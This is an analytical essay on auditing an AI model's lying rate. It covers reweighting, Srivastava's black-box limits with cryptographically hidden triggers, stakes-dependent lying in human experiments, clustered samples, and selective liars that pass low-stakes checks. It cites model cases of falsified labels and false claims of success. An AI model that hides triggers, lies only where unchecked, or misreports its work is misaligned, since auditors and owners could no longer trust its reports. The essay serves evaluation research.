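If a test set has the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions, the auditor can correct the rate by reweighting. Suppose a test set holds 2,700 general statements, 27 of them lies, and 300 statements about payments, 15 of them lies. The overall lying rate is 1.4%, but in use, half of the statements concern payments. The auditor weights each case by its kind's share in use divided by that kind's share in the test set. Payment statements get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and general statements get 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The reweighted rate is 3%, the average of 1% and 5%.

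Statisticians call this importance weighting. It fails if the test set contains no payment statements, because the weight would be 0.5/0 and there would be no statements to apply it to. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states formally that any case that can occur in the target population must also have some chance of occurring in the sample. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give a medical example. If a heart failure study includes too few women, researchers can give those women more weight, but no weights can make an all-male study resemble the general population.

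Any conclusion about the missing group then has to come from extrapolation, which sometimes works. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) describes two simple problems in which the training data covered two squares and the target data covered those two plus two more. A reweighting method did very well on one problem but very badly on the other, where it did worse than ignoring the 200 training points and learning only from four validation points, one in each square.

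Reweighting is also fragile when the test set contains very few of the relevant cases. Suppose the auditor's 3,000 statements include one high-stakes case, and the owner wants high-stakes cases to count for half of the result because of the harm a lie could do there. That single case gets a weight of 1,500. If all the other statements are honest, the estimated lying rate is 0% if that case is honest and 50% if it is a lie.

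Cases of the same kind must also have similar outcomes whether or not they reached the test set. Dockès and colleagues give the example of scans used to predict tumour size. If patients who received a low dose of contrast dye are less likely to enter the dataset, the relationship between image and tumour size in the data differs from the one in the clinic. For the assistant, the payment statements that customers agreed to share would have to contain lies as often as those they kept private.

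Collecting more data from the same source does not remove this kind of bias. A second, independent dataset may not either, because if severely ill patients are hard to recruit for one study, they are probably hard to recruit for others. Similarly, if AI firms withhold their most sensitive conversations from all outside auditors, audits by different organisations will all miss those conversations.

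### Srivastava's limit on black-box evaluation

Reweighting a test set requires knowing which features of a case matter. The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives how wrong a *black-box* evaluator, who sees the model's outputs but can't look inside it, can be without that knowledge.

Some inputs are triggers, on which the model behaves unsafely. On every other input, it behaves exactly as a safe model would. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of inputs in use. This difference between testing and use can be unintentional. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, sold to someone who drives only in a snowy region. For the owner's assistant, the triggers could be high-stakes cases that the test set barely includes.

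Every outcome has a loss between 0 and 1, and *L* is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and all others. A *passive* evaluator draws *m* test inputs at random and estimates the average loss in use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, is no smaller than

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

The argument has four steps:

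1. A single test input is a trigger with probability at most ε, and only a trigger can reveal a difference between the two models.
2. With probability at least (1 − ε)^*m*, none of the *m* inputs is a trigger, and the evaluator sees the same behaviour from both models.
3. In actual use, the average losses of the two models differ by at least δ*L*.
4. An evaluator who can't distinguish the models must give the same estimate for both, so the estimate is far from the truth for at least one of them.

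With ε = 0.00001, *m* = 10,000, δ = 0.1 and *L* = 1, the evaluator expects to see 0.1 triggers and has about a 90% chance of seeing none. The lower bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. If the safe model has zero loss, the unsafe one has a loss of at least 0.1, so the evaluator's average error is at least 2.3 percentage points on a quantity that is either 0% or at least 10%. A tighter version of the proof doubles the bound to about 0.045, because when the sample has no triggers, the safest single guess is 5%, which is off by at least 5 points for one of the models.

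An evaluator who samples test inputs at random would need about 300,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. This is the rule of three again, applied to the trigger rate instead of the lying rate.

Srivastava's bound is strongest when triggers are much more common in use than in testing. The auditor in the running example samples from real traffic, so triggers are equally common in both. If the triggers are the high-stakes cases, ε and δ are both 1/10,000. With *m* = 3,000 and *L* = 1, the lower bound on her error is about 0.0000185 per statement, which is negligible as an error in the average lying rate. But if a loss of 1 stands for $1 million of harm, the same bound amounts to about $185 million over the year's 10 million statements.

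An *adaptive* evaluator, who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers, may do no better at finding triggers in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the triggers so that each new input has the same probability ε of being one, however the evaluator chooses it. The resulting bound on the error is (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), about 0.000002 with the numbers above. This bound is so much smaller because triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing.

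Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers rare for an adaptive evaluator and common in use. The model reacts only to inputs that satisfy a relationship, and nobody can feasibly find such inputs without a secret key. The deployment environment holds the key and can make every input a trigger, while an evaluator without it has almost no chance of producing one. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the evaluator can run the function behind the relationship.

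Looking inside the model can overcome these limits. Srivastava shows that a probe that detects triggers better than chance would let an evaluator estimate the loss in use, provided the evaluator also has samples of real inputs. The preprint states how many samples are enough, but that number is probably too low because the proof treats the flagged inputs as if they were as numerous as the whole sample. When triggers are rare in testing, the probe may flag only a handful of inputs.

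All the lower bounds are worst-case results. They show that a model could exist that defeats every black-box evaluator with a given budget, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. The main results also assume that an unsafe model is indistinguishable from a safe one on all other inputs. A real model that lies about payments might also mislead people about invoices, which would give an evaluator more chances to notice. An evaluator may have good reasons to think that a hidden trigger is unlikely, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model. A test that contains no triggers can't add to those reasons, because a safe model and an unsafe one would both pass it.

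## Whether lying becomes more likely as stakes rise

The assistant's clean record is evidence about its 1,000 high-stakes cases only if it doesn't lie far more often in those cases than in others. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what makes a speaker lie. Higher stakes can make a lie more tempting, but they can also make the speaker more reluctant to lie or bring closer scrutiny.

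### A simple model of temptation

Economists often treat lying as a choice with benefits and costs. A speaker lies when

*G* > *C* + *qF*

Here *G* is what the speaker gains from the lie, *C* is the cost of lying itself, *q* is the chance of detection, and *F* is the penalty for a detected lie, including any loss of the gain.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes three possible drawbacks of misreporting. A tax audit may expose it, a manager who inflates profits has to spend time falsifying the accounts, and people seem to dislike lying even when it has no other drawback. The risk of an audit belongs in *qF*, while the effort and the dislike belong in *C*. Economists call the dislike an intrinsic cost of lying.

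All these terms can depend on the stakes. In the table below, the stakes are the harm that a successful lie would do, and the speaker always gains a tenth of that amount.

| Speaker | $100 at stake, gain $10 | $10,000 at stake, gain $1,000 | $1 million at stake, gain $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: cost of lying $500; 10% chance of a $2,000 penalty | Total cost $700: honest | Total cost $700: lies | Total cost $700: lies |
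| Ben: cost of lying $1; penalty equal to the stakes; chance of detection 5%, 20%, 50% | Total cost $6: lies | Total cost $2,001: honest | Total cost $500,001: honest |
| Cara: cost of lying $500; penalty equal to the stakes; chance of detection 2%, 2%, 50% | Total cost $502: honest | Total cost $700: lies | Total cost $500,500: honest |

Ann's costs stay the same as the stakes rise, but her gain from lying grows, so she never lies below a threshold of $7,000 and always lies above it. An auditor who checks only her $100 statements will find no lies, whether the sample contains 300 statements or 3 million.

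Ben faces more scrutiny as the stakes rise, so he lies about small sums but is honest about large ones. His average lying rate therefore overstates how often he lies when the stakes are high. Cara lies only about mid-sized sums, because nobody looks closely until a million dollars is at stake. She would pass tests at $100 and at $1 million.

Lying can therefore become more or less likely as stakes rise, depending on which term grows fastest. Determining which requires evidence about the particular speaker, or about similar speakers in similar situations.

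A clean check at $100 shows that Ann's cost of lying plus her expected penalty is at least $10. To trust her with $1 million, the owner would need to know that the sum is at least $100,000.

The owner classifies cases by the harm to other people, but *G* is the gain to the speaker, and one can be large when the other is small. A false report that a steam line holds no pressure could kill a repair crew and gain the speaker nothing. The model predicts that lying is more likely when an honest answer would also badly hurt the speaker's interests, as when an engineer has to report a failed safety test the day before a launch.

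Training can make an AI system more or less likely to lie without the system calculating what it would gain or lose. If graders rewarded completed tasks and penalised the lies they noticed, training would push the system towards claiming completion but away from lying. But a lie about a million-dollar payment may never have come up in training, in which case a learned tendency to avoid small lies may not extend to it.

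### Whether the cost of lying is fixed

Ann has a threshold because her cost of lying doesn't grow with the stakes. *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) makes the same assumption about people's intrinsic cost of lying. In its account, an "ethical type" has an infinite cost and never lies, an "economic type" has no cost and lies whenever there is something to gain, and everyone else has a finite cost and lies when the benefit exceeds it. When Kajackaite and Gneezy asked a seminar audience of more than 100 which type they were, all but one said they would lie if the benefit outweighed the cost.

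Low-stakes checks can expose an economic type. They can't distinguish an ethical type from someone whose price nobody has offered yet.

Kartik instead lets the cost grow with the size of the lie, meaning the distance between what the speaker claims and the truth. Each further step away from the truth costs more than the last. Suppose an analyst earns *s* dollars for every percentage point by which he overstates a share's prospects, and overstating by *e* points costs him *ke*² dollars. If his clients believe him, his net benefit is

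*se* − *ke*²

which is largest at *e* = *s*/(2*k*). With *k* = $0.50, he overstates by 1 point when each point is worth $1 and by 20 points when each is worth $20. (In Kartik's full model, listeners expect exaggeration and discount it. Speakers exaggerate anyway, because listeners would take a truthful report to mean something worse than the truth.)

This kind of liar exaggerates slightly when stakes are low, which can warn an auditor whose check is fine enough to detect it. There is no such warning if the liar is as reluctant to tell a small lie as a large one, or if the question leaves no room for a small lie, such as whether a backup finished.

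The size of a lie, meaning how far it is from the truth, is also different from its stakes. If a line is pressurized, "The line holds no pressure" is equally far from the truth whether or not anyone is about to open it. A speaker whose reluctance to lie depends only on the size of the lie won't become more reluctant as the potential harm grows.

### Gains to the liar and losses to others

Experiments suggest that people's reluctance to lie depends on the harm it would do, at least when the sums are small. In Gneezy's *Deception* (2005), a sender who knows how much each option would pay sends a true or false message to a receiver, who then chooses an option. According to Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg's *Deception* (2013), Gneezy's subjects deceived mainly when they gained a lot or imposed little loss. They argue that guilt can explain this pattern but a fixed aversion to lying can't.

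If guilt is the explanation, high stakes can make lying more likely because the speaker may gain more, but they also make it less likely because the listener loses more.

Gneezy and Kajackaite (2020), in *Externalities, stakes, and lying*, tested how lying changes when the liar's gain and another person's loss rise together. They had 600 people in Berlin each open one of ten boxes on a screen and report the number inside, from 1 to 10. They paid each person that many euros, and participants could expect the experimenters to see the true number later. In half of the groups, a second person received 11 euros minus the reported number, so each euro gained by lying came out of that person's payment. They also ran both versions with other groups for five times as much money, up to 50 euros.

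| Version | Senders | Reported too high a number | Claimed the maximum falsely | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, nobody else loses | 200 | 41% | 30% | 7.78 |
| Low stakes, another person loses | 200 | 36.5% | 14% | 7.05 |
| High stakes, nobody else loses | 100 | 40% | 22% | 7.50 |
| High stakes, another person loses | 100 | 38% | 17% | 7.34 |

At low stakes, people told smaller lies when someone else would pay for them, and the share who falsely claimed the maximum fell from 30% to 14%. At high stakes, the fall from 22% to 17% was too small to distinguish from chance. Gneezy and Kajackaite conclude that harm to another person restrains lying only when stakes are low.

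The evidence for this is weak, though it would be bad news for the owner if true. The high-stakes groups were half the size, so the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the true gap could still be almost as large as the original 16 points. Raising the stakes also made no significant difference within either version of the game.

In the same experiment, the amount a person could gain by lying had a much larger effect. In the low-stakes version where nobody else loses, 93% of people who saw a 1 and could gain nine euros by lying reported a higher number, compared with 19% of those who saw a 9 and could gain only one. Multiplying every payment by five hardly changed the overall rate. One possible explanation is that people compare their result with the others on offer and pay less attention to the absolute sum. If so, a test that only raises the payoff of every outcome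 could miss the kind of temptation that matters, which is a large difference between what honesty and lying bring.

### Fear of exposure

In an earlier experiment, Kajackaite and Gneezy tried to separate people's intrinsic aversion to lying from their fear of being caught. It had 1,200 participants at the University of California, San Diego, in 16 groups of 75. In the basic "cheating game", each person rolled a die in private and reported the number. Reporting a 5 earned a prize of $1, $5, $20 or $50, depending on the group.

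In the "mind game", each person first thought of a number, then rolled the die and reported whether the two matched. The prizes and the odds were the same, but now no one could have detected a lie, even with a hidden camera.

An honest group should report winning about one time in six, so the excess over 16.7% in each game must come from lies or luck, though nobody knows which individuals lied. If a share *L* of the people who lost claim to have won, the share of reported wins is 1/6 + (5/6)*L*. Solving for *L* gives the estimates in the table.

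| Prize | Cheating game: reported wins | Implied share of losers who lied | Mind game: reported wins | Implied share of losers who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 10% | 32% | 18% |
| $5 | 29% | 15% | 47% | 36% |
| $20 | 33% | 20% | 41% | 29% |
| $50 | 23% | 8% | 49% | 39% |

Lying increased with the prize in the mind game, but the prize had no significant effect in the cheating game. With only 75 people in each group, a figure such as 49% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the dip at $20 is weak evidence of a real drop. Two other versions of the games support this pattern. When winning in the mind game took the prize away from another participant, reported wins rose from 28% at $1 to 49% at $20 and $50. When participants in the cheating game first had to do 15 minutes of tedious unpaid typing, reported wins stayed between 29% and 32% at every prize.

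Kajackaite and Gneezy attribute the difference to a fear of exposure that grows with the prize. In the model's terms, *G* and *qF* rise together in the cheating game and roughly cancel. The mind game removes *qF*, so the gain has its full effect. Even so, at least half of the participants didn't lie for $50.

Other results fit this explanation to varying degrees. Gibson and colleagues, whose study Kajackaite and Gneezy review, had participants act as chief executives reporting earnings and told them misreporting was legal. Lying rose from 18% to 79% as it became more profitable. By contrast, Mazar and colleagues paid people between 10 cents and $5 for each puzzle they claimed to have solved, and found some false claims at 10 and 50 cents but none at $2.50 or $5.

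Abeler and colleagues telephoned a representative sample of Germans and asked them to toss a coin at home and report the result. Very few seem to have cheated, although nobody else could see the coin. Kajackaite and Gneezy have no explanation for why their own students behaved so differently.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond's meta-analysis of die-roll experiments found almost no increase in the average report when the stakes rose 500-fold. Kajackaite and Gneezy note that this finding relies largely on their own data, which makes it weaker evidence that stakes don't matter. People in a die-roll game also have some reason to worry about exposure, so a flat result there doesn't contradict the mind game result.

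The question is still open for the simplest of these games. Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo registered a new trial in April 2026, *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, to test whether incentives affect lying about a die roll.

For the owner, the important difference between the two games is whether the speaker could expect to be caught. A false claim that a public website is down resembles the cheating game, because someone can check. An invented account of a file that nobody else will open is closer to the mind game, where higher stakes led to more lies.

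### Lost wallets

The largest experiment suggests that dishonesty becomes less likely as stakes rise. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet on the street, then left. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing business cards, a shopping list and a key, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers recorded whether the employee emailed the owner within 100 days.

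Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In 38 of the 40 countries, the reporting rate was higher for wallets with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also used wallets containing $94.15. Reporting in those three countries rose from 46% with no money to 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15.

Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this. Security cameras, bystanders and differences in American lost-property laws didn't meaningfully change the effect of money. The wallets that the researchers collected still contained more than 98% of the money, so employees weren't pocketing the cash and returning the rest.

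Concern for the owner explains part of it. In the same three countries, employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which has value only to its owner. Cohn and colleagues attribute the rest to theft aversion. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. In the model, this means *C* grows with the stakes, and here it grew faster than *G*.

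An employee who doesn't return a wallet hasn't lied, though, and may just have been busy or forgetful. Someone who feels like a thief for keeping $94 might still feel comfortable slightly distorting a report.

Harm can rise even as the rate of dishonesty falls. Employees failed to report 39% of the wallets with $13.45 and 28% of those with $94.15. If all the money in unreported wallets was lost, the average loss across all wallets, reported or not, rose from about $5 to $26.

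Cohn and colleagues also asked 299 non-experts and 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results. The non-experts expected reporting to fall from 73% with no money to 65% and then 55% as the sum rose. The economists expected 69%, 69% and 66%. Both groups were wrong about the direction, so an owner probably shouldn't rely on intuition about how stakes affect honesty either.

### How small the experimental stakes are

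The largest prize in these lying experiments was about $50, and the fullest wallet held less than $100. In the table of Ann, Ben and Cara, a million-dollar lie earns the speaker $100,000, which is 2,000 times the top prize in the mind game. Kajackaite and Gneezy ask what would happen with a $500 prize.

Their results show roughly how much the answer depends on which trend is extended. In the mind game, the implied share of liars rose from 18% at $1 to 39% at $50, or about 12 points for each tenfold increase in the prize. If that trend continued, 78% would lie for $100,000. The cheating game has no clear trend, so extending it would leave the share at its average of about 13%. Neither number is a forecast, because the share could level off once only ethical types are still honest, or rise steeply once the sum is enough to change someone's life.

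People who handle large sums also differ from students in die-roll experiments. Banks screen them, auditors check their work, and a reputation built over years may be worth more to them than anything they could gain from a single lie. These safeguards could make lying rarer at high stakes in practice, but only where someone maintains them.

### Pressure and stated harm in language models

People's feelings about theft are poor evidence of how an AI assistant behaves, because its equivalent of *C* comes from training. Tests on language models are more direct evidence, although many vary something other than the stakes.

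Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra comes close to isolating the effect of harm. Astra falsified no data labels in the 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. At the original rate, those runs would have produced about 34 falsifications, so chance can't explain the difference. The upper bound on the falsification rate in those runs is 0.015%, less than a tenth of the original rate.

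This resembles the restraint that Gneezy found in people whose lies would cost someone else a lot. But Apollo's explanation may also have worked as an instruction to be careful, or made the test easier to recognise. The explanation raised the stated harm without giving the model more to gain from a false label, whereas both increase in the owner's worst case.

Other tests put pressure on the model without varying the stakes. The MASK results show that models will lie when a prompt gives them a conflicting goal, but not whether a stronger conflict would produce more lies. An auditor can't rank the benchmark's six forms of pressure by strength, because nobody can say whether a request to invent statistics puts more pressure on a model than a request to stand by an earlier falsehood.

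OpenAI's results for gpt-5-thinking suggest that a model is more likely to lie when it has more to gain by lying. The model was deceptive about eight times as often in coding tasks with an obstacle it couldn't overcome as in ordinary production responses. In those coding tasks, an honest answer would admit failure, so the model had more to gain by falsely claiming success. But the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways, so the larger gain may not explain the whole difference.

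A cleaner experiment would keep the task and the truth fixed and change one thing at a time. Suppose an assistant is given a log showing that a backup failed and has to report whether it finished. One set of prompts could vary what depends on the backup, from a folder of holiday photographs to a hospital's records. Another could vary what happens to the assistant if it reports honestly, from nothing to the cancellation of its whole task. A third could vary whether anyone else can read the log. In each version, the experimenter would also ask a neutral question about the log, to confirm that a false report did not come from misreading it.

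Such an experiment measures how a model responds to stakes described in a prompt. If the model treats the hospital as fiction, its answers may not predict what it would report to a real hospital.

### Testing at several levels of stakes

The auditor can sort statements into levels by what is at stake and estimate a lying rate for each. An owner who doesn't know whether higher stakes raise or lower that rate shouldn't pool all the checks into one average.

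Suppose she uses four levels and wants an upper bound of 1% at each. At 95% confidence, one level needs 299 clean checks. If she wants 95% confidence that all four bounds hold together, she can allow each a 1.25% chance of error. This requires 437 clean checks per level, or 1,748 in total, which is fewer than the 3,000 she drew at random from the assistant's statements.

Sorting the results this way also reveals trends that are lost in an average. If she finds 0, 0, 2 and 9 lies, from the lowest level to the highest, the overall rate is 0.6%, but the rate at the highest level is 2.1%. She would need larger samples to detect small differences, with about 2,300 checks at each level for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% lying rate at one level from 2% at another.

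Dollar amounts alone are a poor way to define the stakes levels, since the experiments suggest that gain, harm and the chance of exposure have different effects. Among statements about million-dollar payments, the auditor could separate those where an honest answer would be unwelcome from those where the assistant would lose nothing by giving one. She could also separate statements that someone else will routinely verify from those that nobody will check.

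The owner can change some of these conditions. Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest reducing the incentive to cheat where people have little fear of exposure. The owner could do this for the assistant by accepting "the backup failed" as a successful report, so that a false claim of completion brings no extra reward. Where the owner can't reduce the gain, they can increase scrutiny as the stakes rise, as happens with Ben.

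A trend across lower stakes can mislead if the highest stakes haven't occurred yet. Suppose the assistant will handle million-dollar payments next year, but its largest so far have been $5,000. Ann, who would start lying at $7,000, would be honest at $100, $1,000 and $5,000, so her lying rate would appear to stay at zero. The auditor's report should therefore give the highest level tested next to the level that matters: no lies in 299 statements about payments of around $5,000, and no evidence about payments 200 times larger.

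## Why statements by one speaker are not independent draws

The 299 checks at each level of stakes count as 299 independent pieces of evidence only if, for a given lying rate, knowing whether one statement is honest doesn't help predict whether the next one is. Statements by a single assistant often fail this condition. Those in the same conversation tend to be honest or dishonest together, so a sample of them can contain less evidence than the same number of independent statements. The assistant may also follow a single policy about where to lie, in which case even a huge sample of ordinary statements may contain no evidence about the high-stakes ones.

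### Clustering and the design effect

Suppose the auditor saves time by drawing 100 conversations at random and checking all 30 statements in each. If the assistant falsely tells a customer that it has sent a refund, it will probably repeat or defend the claim later in the conversation. She therefore learns less from 30 statements in one conversation than from one statement in each of 30 conversations.

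Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ. At ρ = 0, statements in the same conversation are no more alike than statements from different ones. At ρ = 1, every conversation consists entirely of lies or contains none. If a lie scores 1, any other statement scores 0, and each score has variance *v*, then the total score for a conversation of *m* statements has variance

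*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the statements were independent, the variance would be *mv*, so clustering multiplies it by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. This factor is called the *design effect*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to the survey statistician Kish. The *effective sample size* is the sample size divided by the design effect.

With 30 statements per conversation and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The auditor's 3,000 statements count as about 440 independent ones, and her upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

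| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound if no lies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | about 1,220 | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | about 440 | 0.68% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | about 190 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% |

In the last row, each conversation counts as one observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about reading tests in which a language model answers several questions about the same passage.

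Clustering matters much less if the auditor draws statements one at a time, as in the running example. If the year's 10 million statements came in conversations of 30, only about 13 pairs of statements in her sample of 3,000 would share a conversation. Abadie and colleagues, whom *GYROval* cites, show that correlation within clusters isn't enough to require a correction. The need for one depends on how the researchers drew the sample and assigned any treatments.

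Reading whole conversations may not save time either. At ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 statements in the 100 conversations give the same bound as about 440 separately drawn statements, which would take 37 hours to check at five minutes each. Checking all 3,000 would be quicker only if each statement took less than about 45 seconds.

Tests of AI models also produce clustered answers, because developers often write many prompts from one template or sample several answers to the same prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that with 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts would count as about 880 independent ones. It also counts an expert's hundred probes as a single trial if each probe is based on the previous answer.

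For Claude 2's model card, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

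### Why a clean record cannot reveal ρ

An auditor cannot estimate ρ from a record with no lies, because the estimate depends on whether lies cluster together. NCHS's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide to American health surveys, defines the design effect as the variance under the actual sampling plan divided by the variance in a simple random sample of the same size. If no statement is a lie, both estimated variances are zero, so their ratio is undefined.

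Slides from the FCSM, a US federal committee on statistical methods, recommend using the actual sample size in this situation when checking whether a survey meets the minimum size. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether to publish a table, but an auditor who used it to compute her bound would be assuming that ρ is zero.

An auditor could estimate ρ, the correlation between lies in the same conversation, from an earlier audit that found lies. Suppose that audit covered 100 conversations of 30 statements each and found 30 lies. If each lie was in a different conversation, ρ would be about zero, but if three conversations contained ten lies each, it would be about 0.3. The estimate is useful only if the current version's lies cluster in the same way.

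Even with the right ρ, the correction is approximate. The design effect describes how much an average varies, but the bound depends on the chance of finding no lies. Two assistants with the same ρ can have quite different chances of producing a sample with no lies. With ρ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.6% if a few conversations contain many lies and the rest contain none, but about 0.33% in a beta-binomial model, where each conversation has its own lying rate drawn from a smooth curve. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends the beta-binomial model over putting the effective sample size into the ordinary formula.

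*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations of clustered test questions that only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Such a model must still assume how rates vary between clusters, and a record with no observed lies gives little evidence for choosing that assumption.

The auditor can avoid choosing ρ by counting conversations. If 100 sampled conversations contain no lies, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 3% of all conversations contain one. If conversations are equally long, the same limit applies to the lying rate per statement.

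### When longer tests stop helping

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model a series of tests whose outcomes can depend on one another, for systems such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown. The overall failure rate is *x*, and λ is the chance that one failure follows another. If λ = *x*, the tests are independent, and *n* of them all succeed with probability (1 − *x*)^*n*. If λ = 1, either every test fails or every test succeeds, so the chance that all succeed is 1 − *x* however many tests there are. In that case, a system that fails 1 time in 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests.

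A long run of clean checks can reduce an auditor's confidence that an assistant is honest enough. Suppose she wants a lying rate of at most 1 in 10,000. She is 95% sure that the assistant lies independently in 1 statement out of 100,000. She gives a 5% chance that it lies in 1 statement out of 1,000 on average, but that its lies all come together, so any run of checks has a 99.9% chance of being clean. After 3,000 clean checks, she is still about 95% confident that the assistant meets her limit. Her confidence falls to 49% after 300,000 clean checks and to about 0.1% after a million. The first kind of assistant should have told about ten lies by then, so the second kind better explains a perfect record.

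This collapse happens because she has ruled out an assistant that never lies. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that doubts about independence matter much less if the assessor allows that the software may have no faults. But they give realistic reasons why an unreliable system might pass every test, such as tests that are easier than real use. For an assistant that lies only when the stakes are high, every low-stakes check is such a test.

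### A noisy suspect and a selective one

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant is a bad type and a 90% chance that it never lies. A clean record changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance that the bad type passes / chance that the good type passes)

The ratio in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. The good type always passes, so the ratio equals the bad type's chance of passing. The odds before the audit are 1 to 9.

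If the bad type is a noisy liar that lies in 1% of statements, it has almost no chance of passing 3,000 checks, so the owner's suspicion falls to practically nothing. But a selective liar that never lies at low stakes is certain to pass 3,000 low-stakes checks, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the suspicion stays at 10%.

| Bad type's lying rate at low stakes | Chance of passing 3,000 low-stakes checks | Owner's suspicion afterwards |
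|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 12 trillion | about 1 in 110 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 7.6% |
| Zero | 100% | 10% |

More checks of the same kind don't help with the last type, because it passes every one with probability 1. Three million clean low-stakes checks would still leave the suspicion at 10%. This result depends on the selective liar never lying in ordinary statements. If it also lied in 1 of every 1,000 of them, a clean record would be strong evidence that the speaker is not a selective liar, as the second row shows.

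An owner who suspects both types should divide the 10% between them. With 5% on the 1% noisy liar and 5% on the selective liar, the clean record rules out the noisy one and leaves a 5.3% chance of the selective one. Total suspicion nearly halves, but the selective liar becomes slightly more likely than before.

High-stakes checks are much more informative. If the selective liar lies in half of high-stakes cases, five clean checks of such cases reduce a 10% suspicion to about 0.35%, provided the assistant can't tell it is being checked. A test's value depends on how differently the good and bad types behave in it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* illustrates this with an attack campaign that makes 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones misbehave. If the campaign fails on a model, a 10% suspicion that the model is unsafe falls to 1.2%. A campaign that worked on 90% of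 both groups would provide no evidence about which kind a model is.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) states in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no rule can distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same distribution of test results. This general problem also underlies Srivastava's limit. He adds that behavioural tests can still find specific failures and bound misbehaviour under the conditions tested.

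A shared policy also affects how lies are distributed across the unchecked cases. Suppose a firm has 1,000 human clerks who each handle one high-stakes case, and each has an independent 10% chance of being dishonest. If the dishonest clerks all lie, the firm can expect about 100 lies. If 1,000 copies of one AI model handle the same cases, and there is a 10% chance that the model is a selective liar, the expected number is also 100. But because the copies share a policy, the actual number would be either zero or 1,000, and using more copies wouldn't reduce the 10% chance that they all lie.

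### Exchangeability

The auditor can apply her bound to unchecked cases only if they are exchangeable with the checked ones. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) gives the example of a drug that researchers give at several doses to men and women from different ethnic groups. The researchers would be reluctant to treat all the responses as exchangeable, but could often do so for people of the same sex and ethnic group who received the same dose. The stakes of a statement are like the dose. If the assistant's policy depends on the stakes, knowing that a case is high-stakes changes how likely it is to contain a lie, so a low-stakes case can't stand in for a high-stakes one.

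Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, explains de Finetti's theorem that an indefinitely long exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws that share one unknown chance. An auditor learns about unchecked statements because each check gives her evidence about that shared chance. If low-stakes and high-stakes statements have different chances of being lies, she can learn about the high-stakes ones from checking the low-stakes ones only if she has a reason to think the two chances are related.

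Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, treat the step from a sample to a new individual as the central task of inference. A factor that nobody recorded can make that step fail. In an example that Lindley takes from their work, 50% of treated patients died, compared with 60% of untreated ones, so the treatment seemed to help. But when researchers split the patients into two groups by a factor they had overlooked, the death rate in each group was 10 percentage points higher for treated patients. The treatment had seemed to help because 30 of the 40 treated patients came from the group with the lower death rate.

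Lindley considers exchangeability a personal judgement and expects further experiments to settle disagreements about it. Here, experiments can do that only if the people who disagree expect different results. A developer who thinks the assistant is always honest and an owner who suspects it lies selectively both predict that the next low-stakes check will find no lie, so its result can't bring their views closer together.

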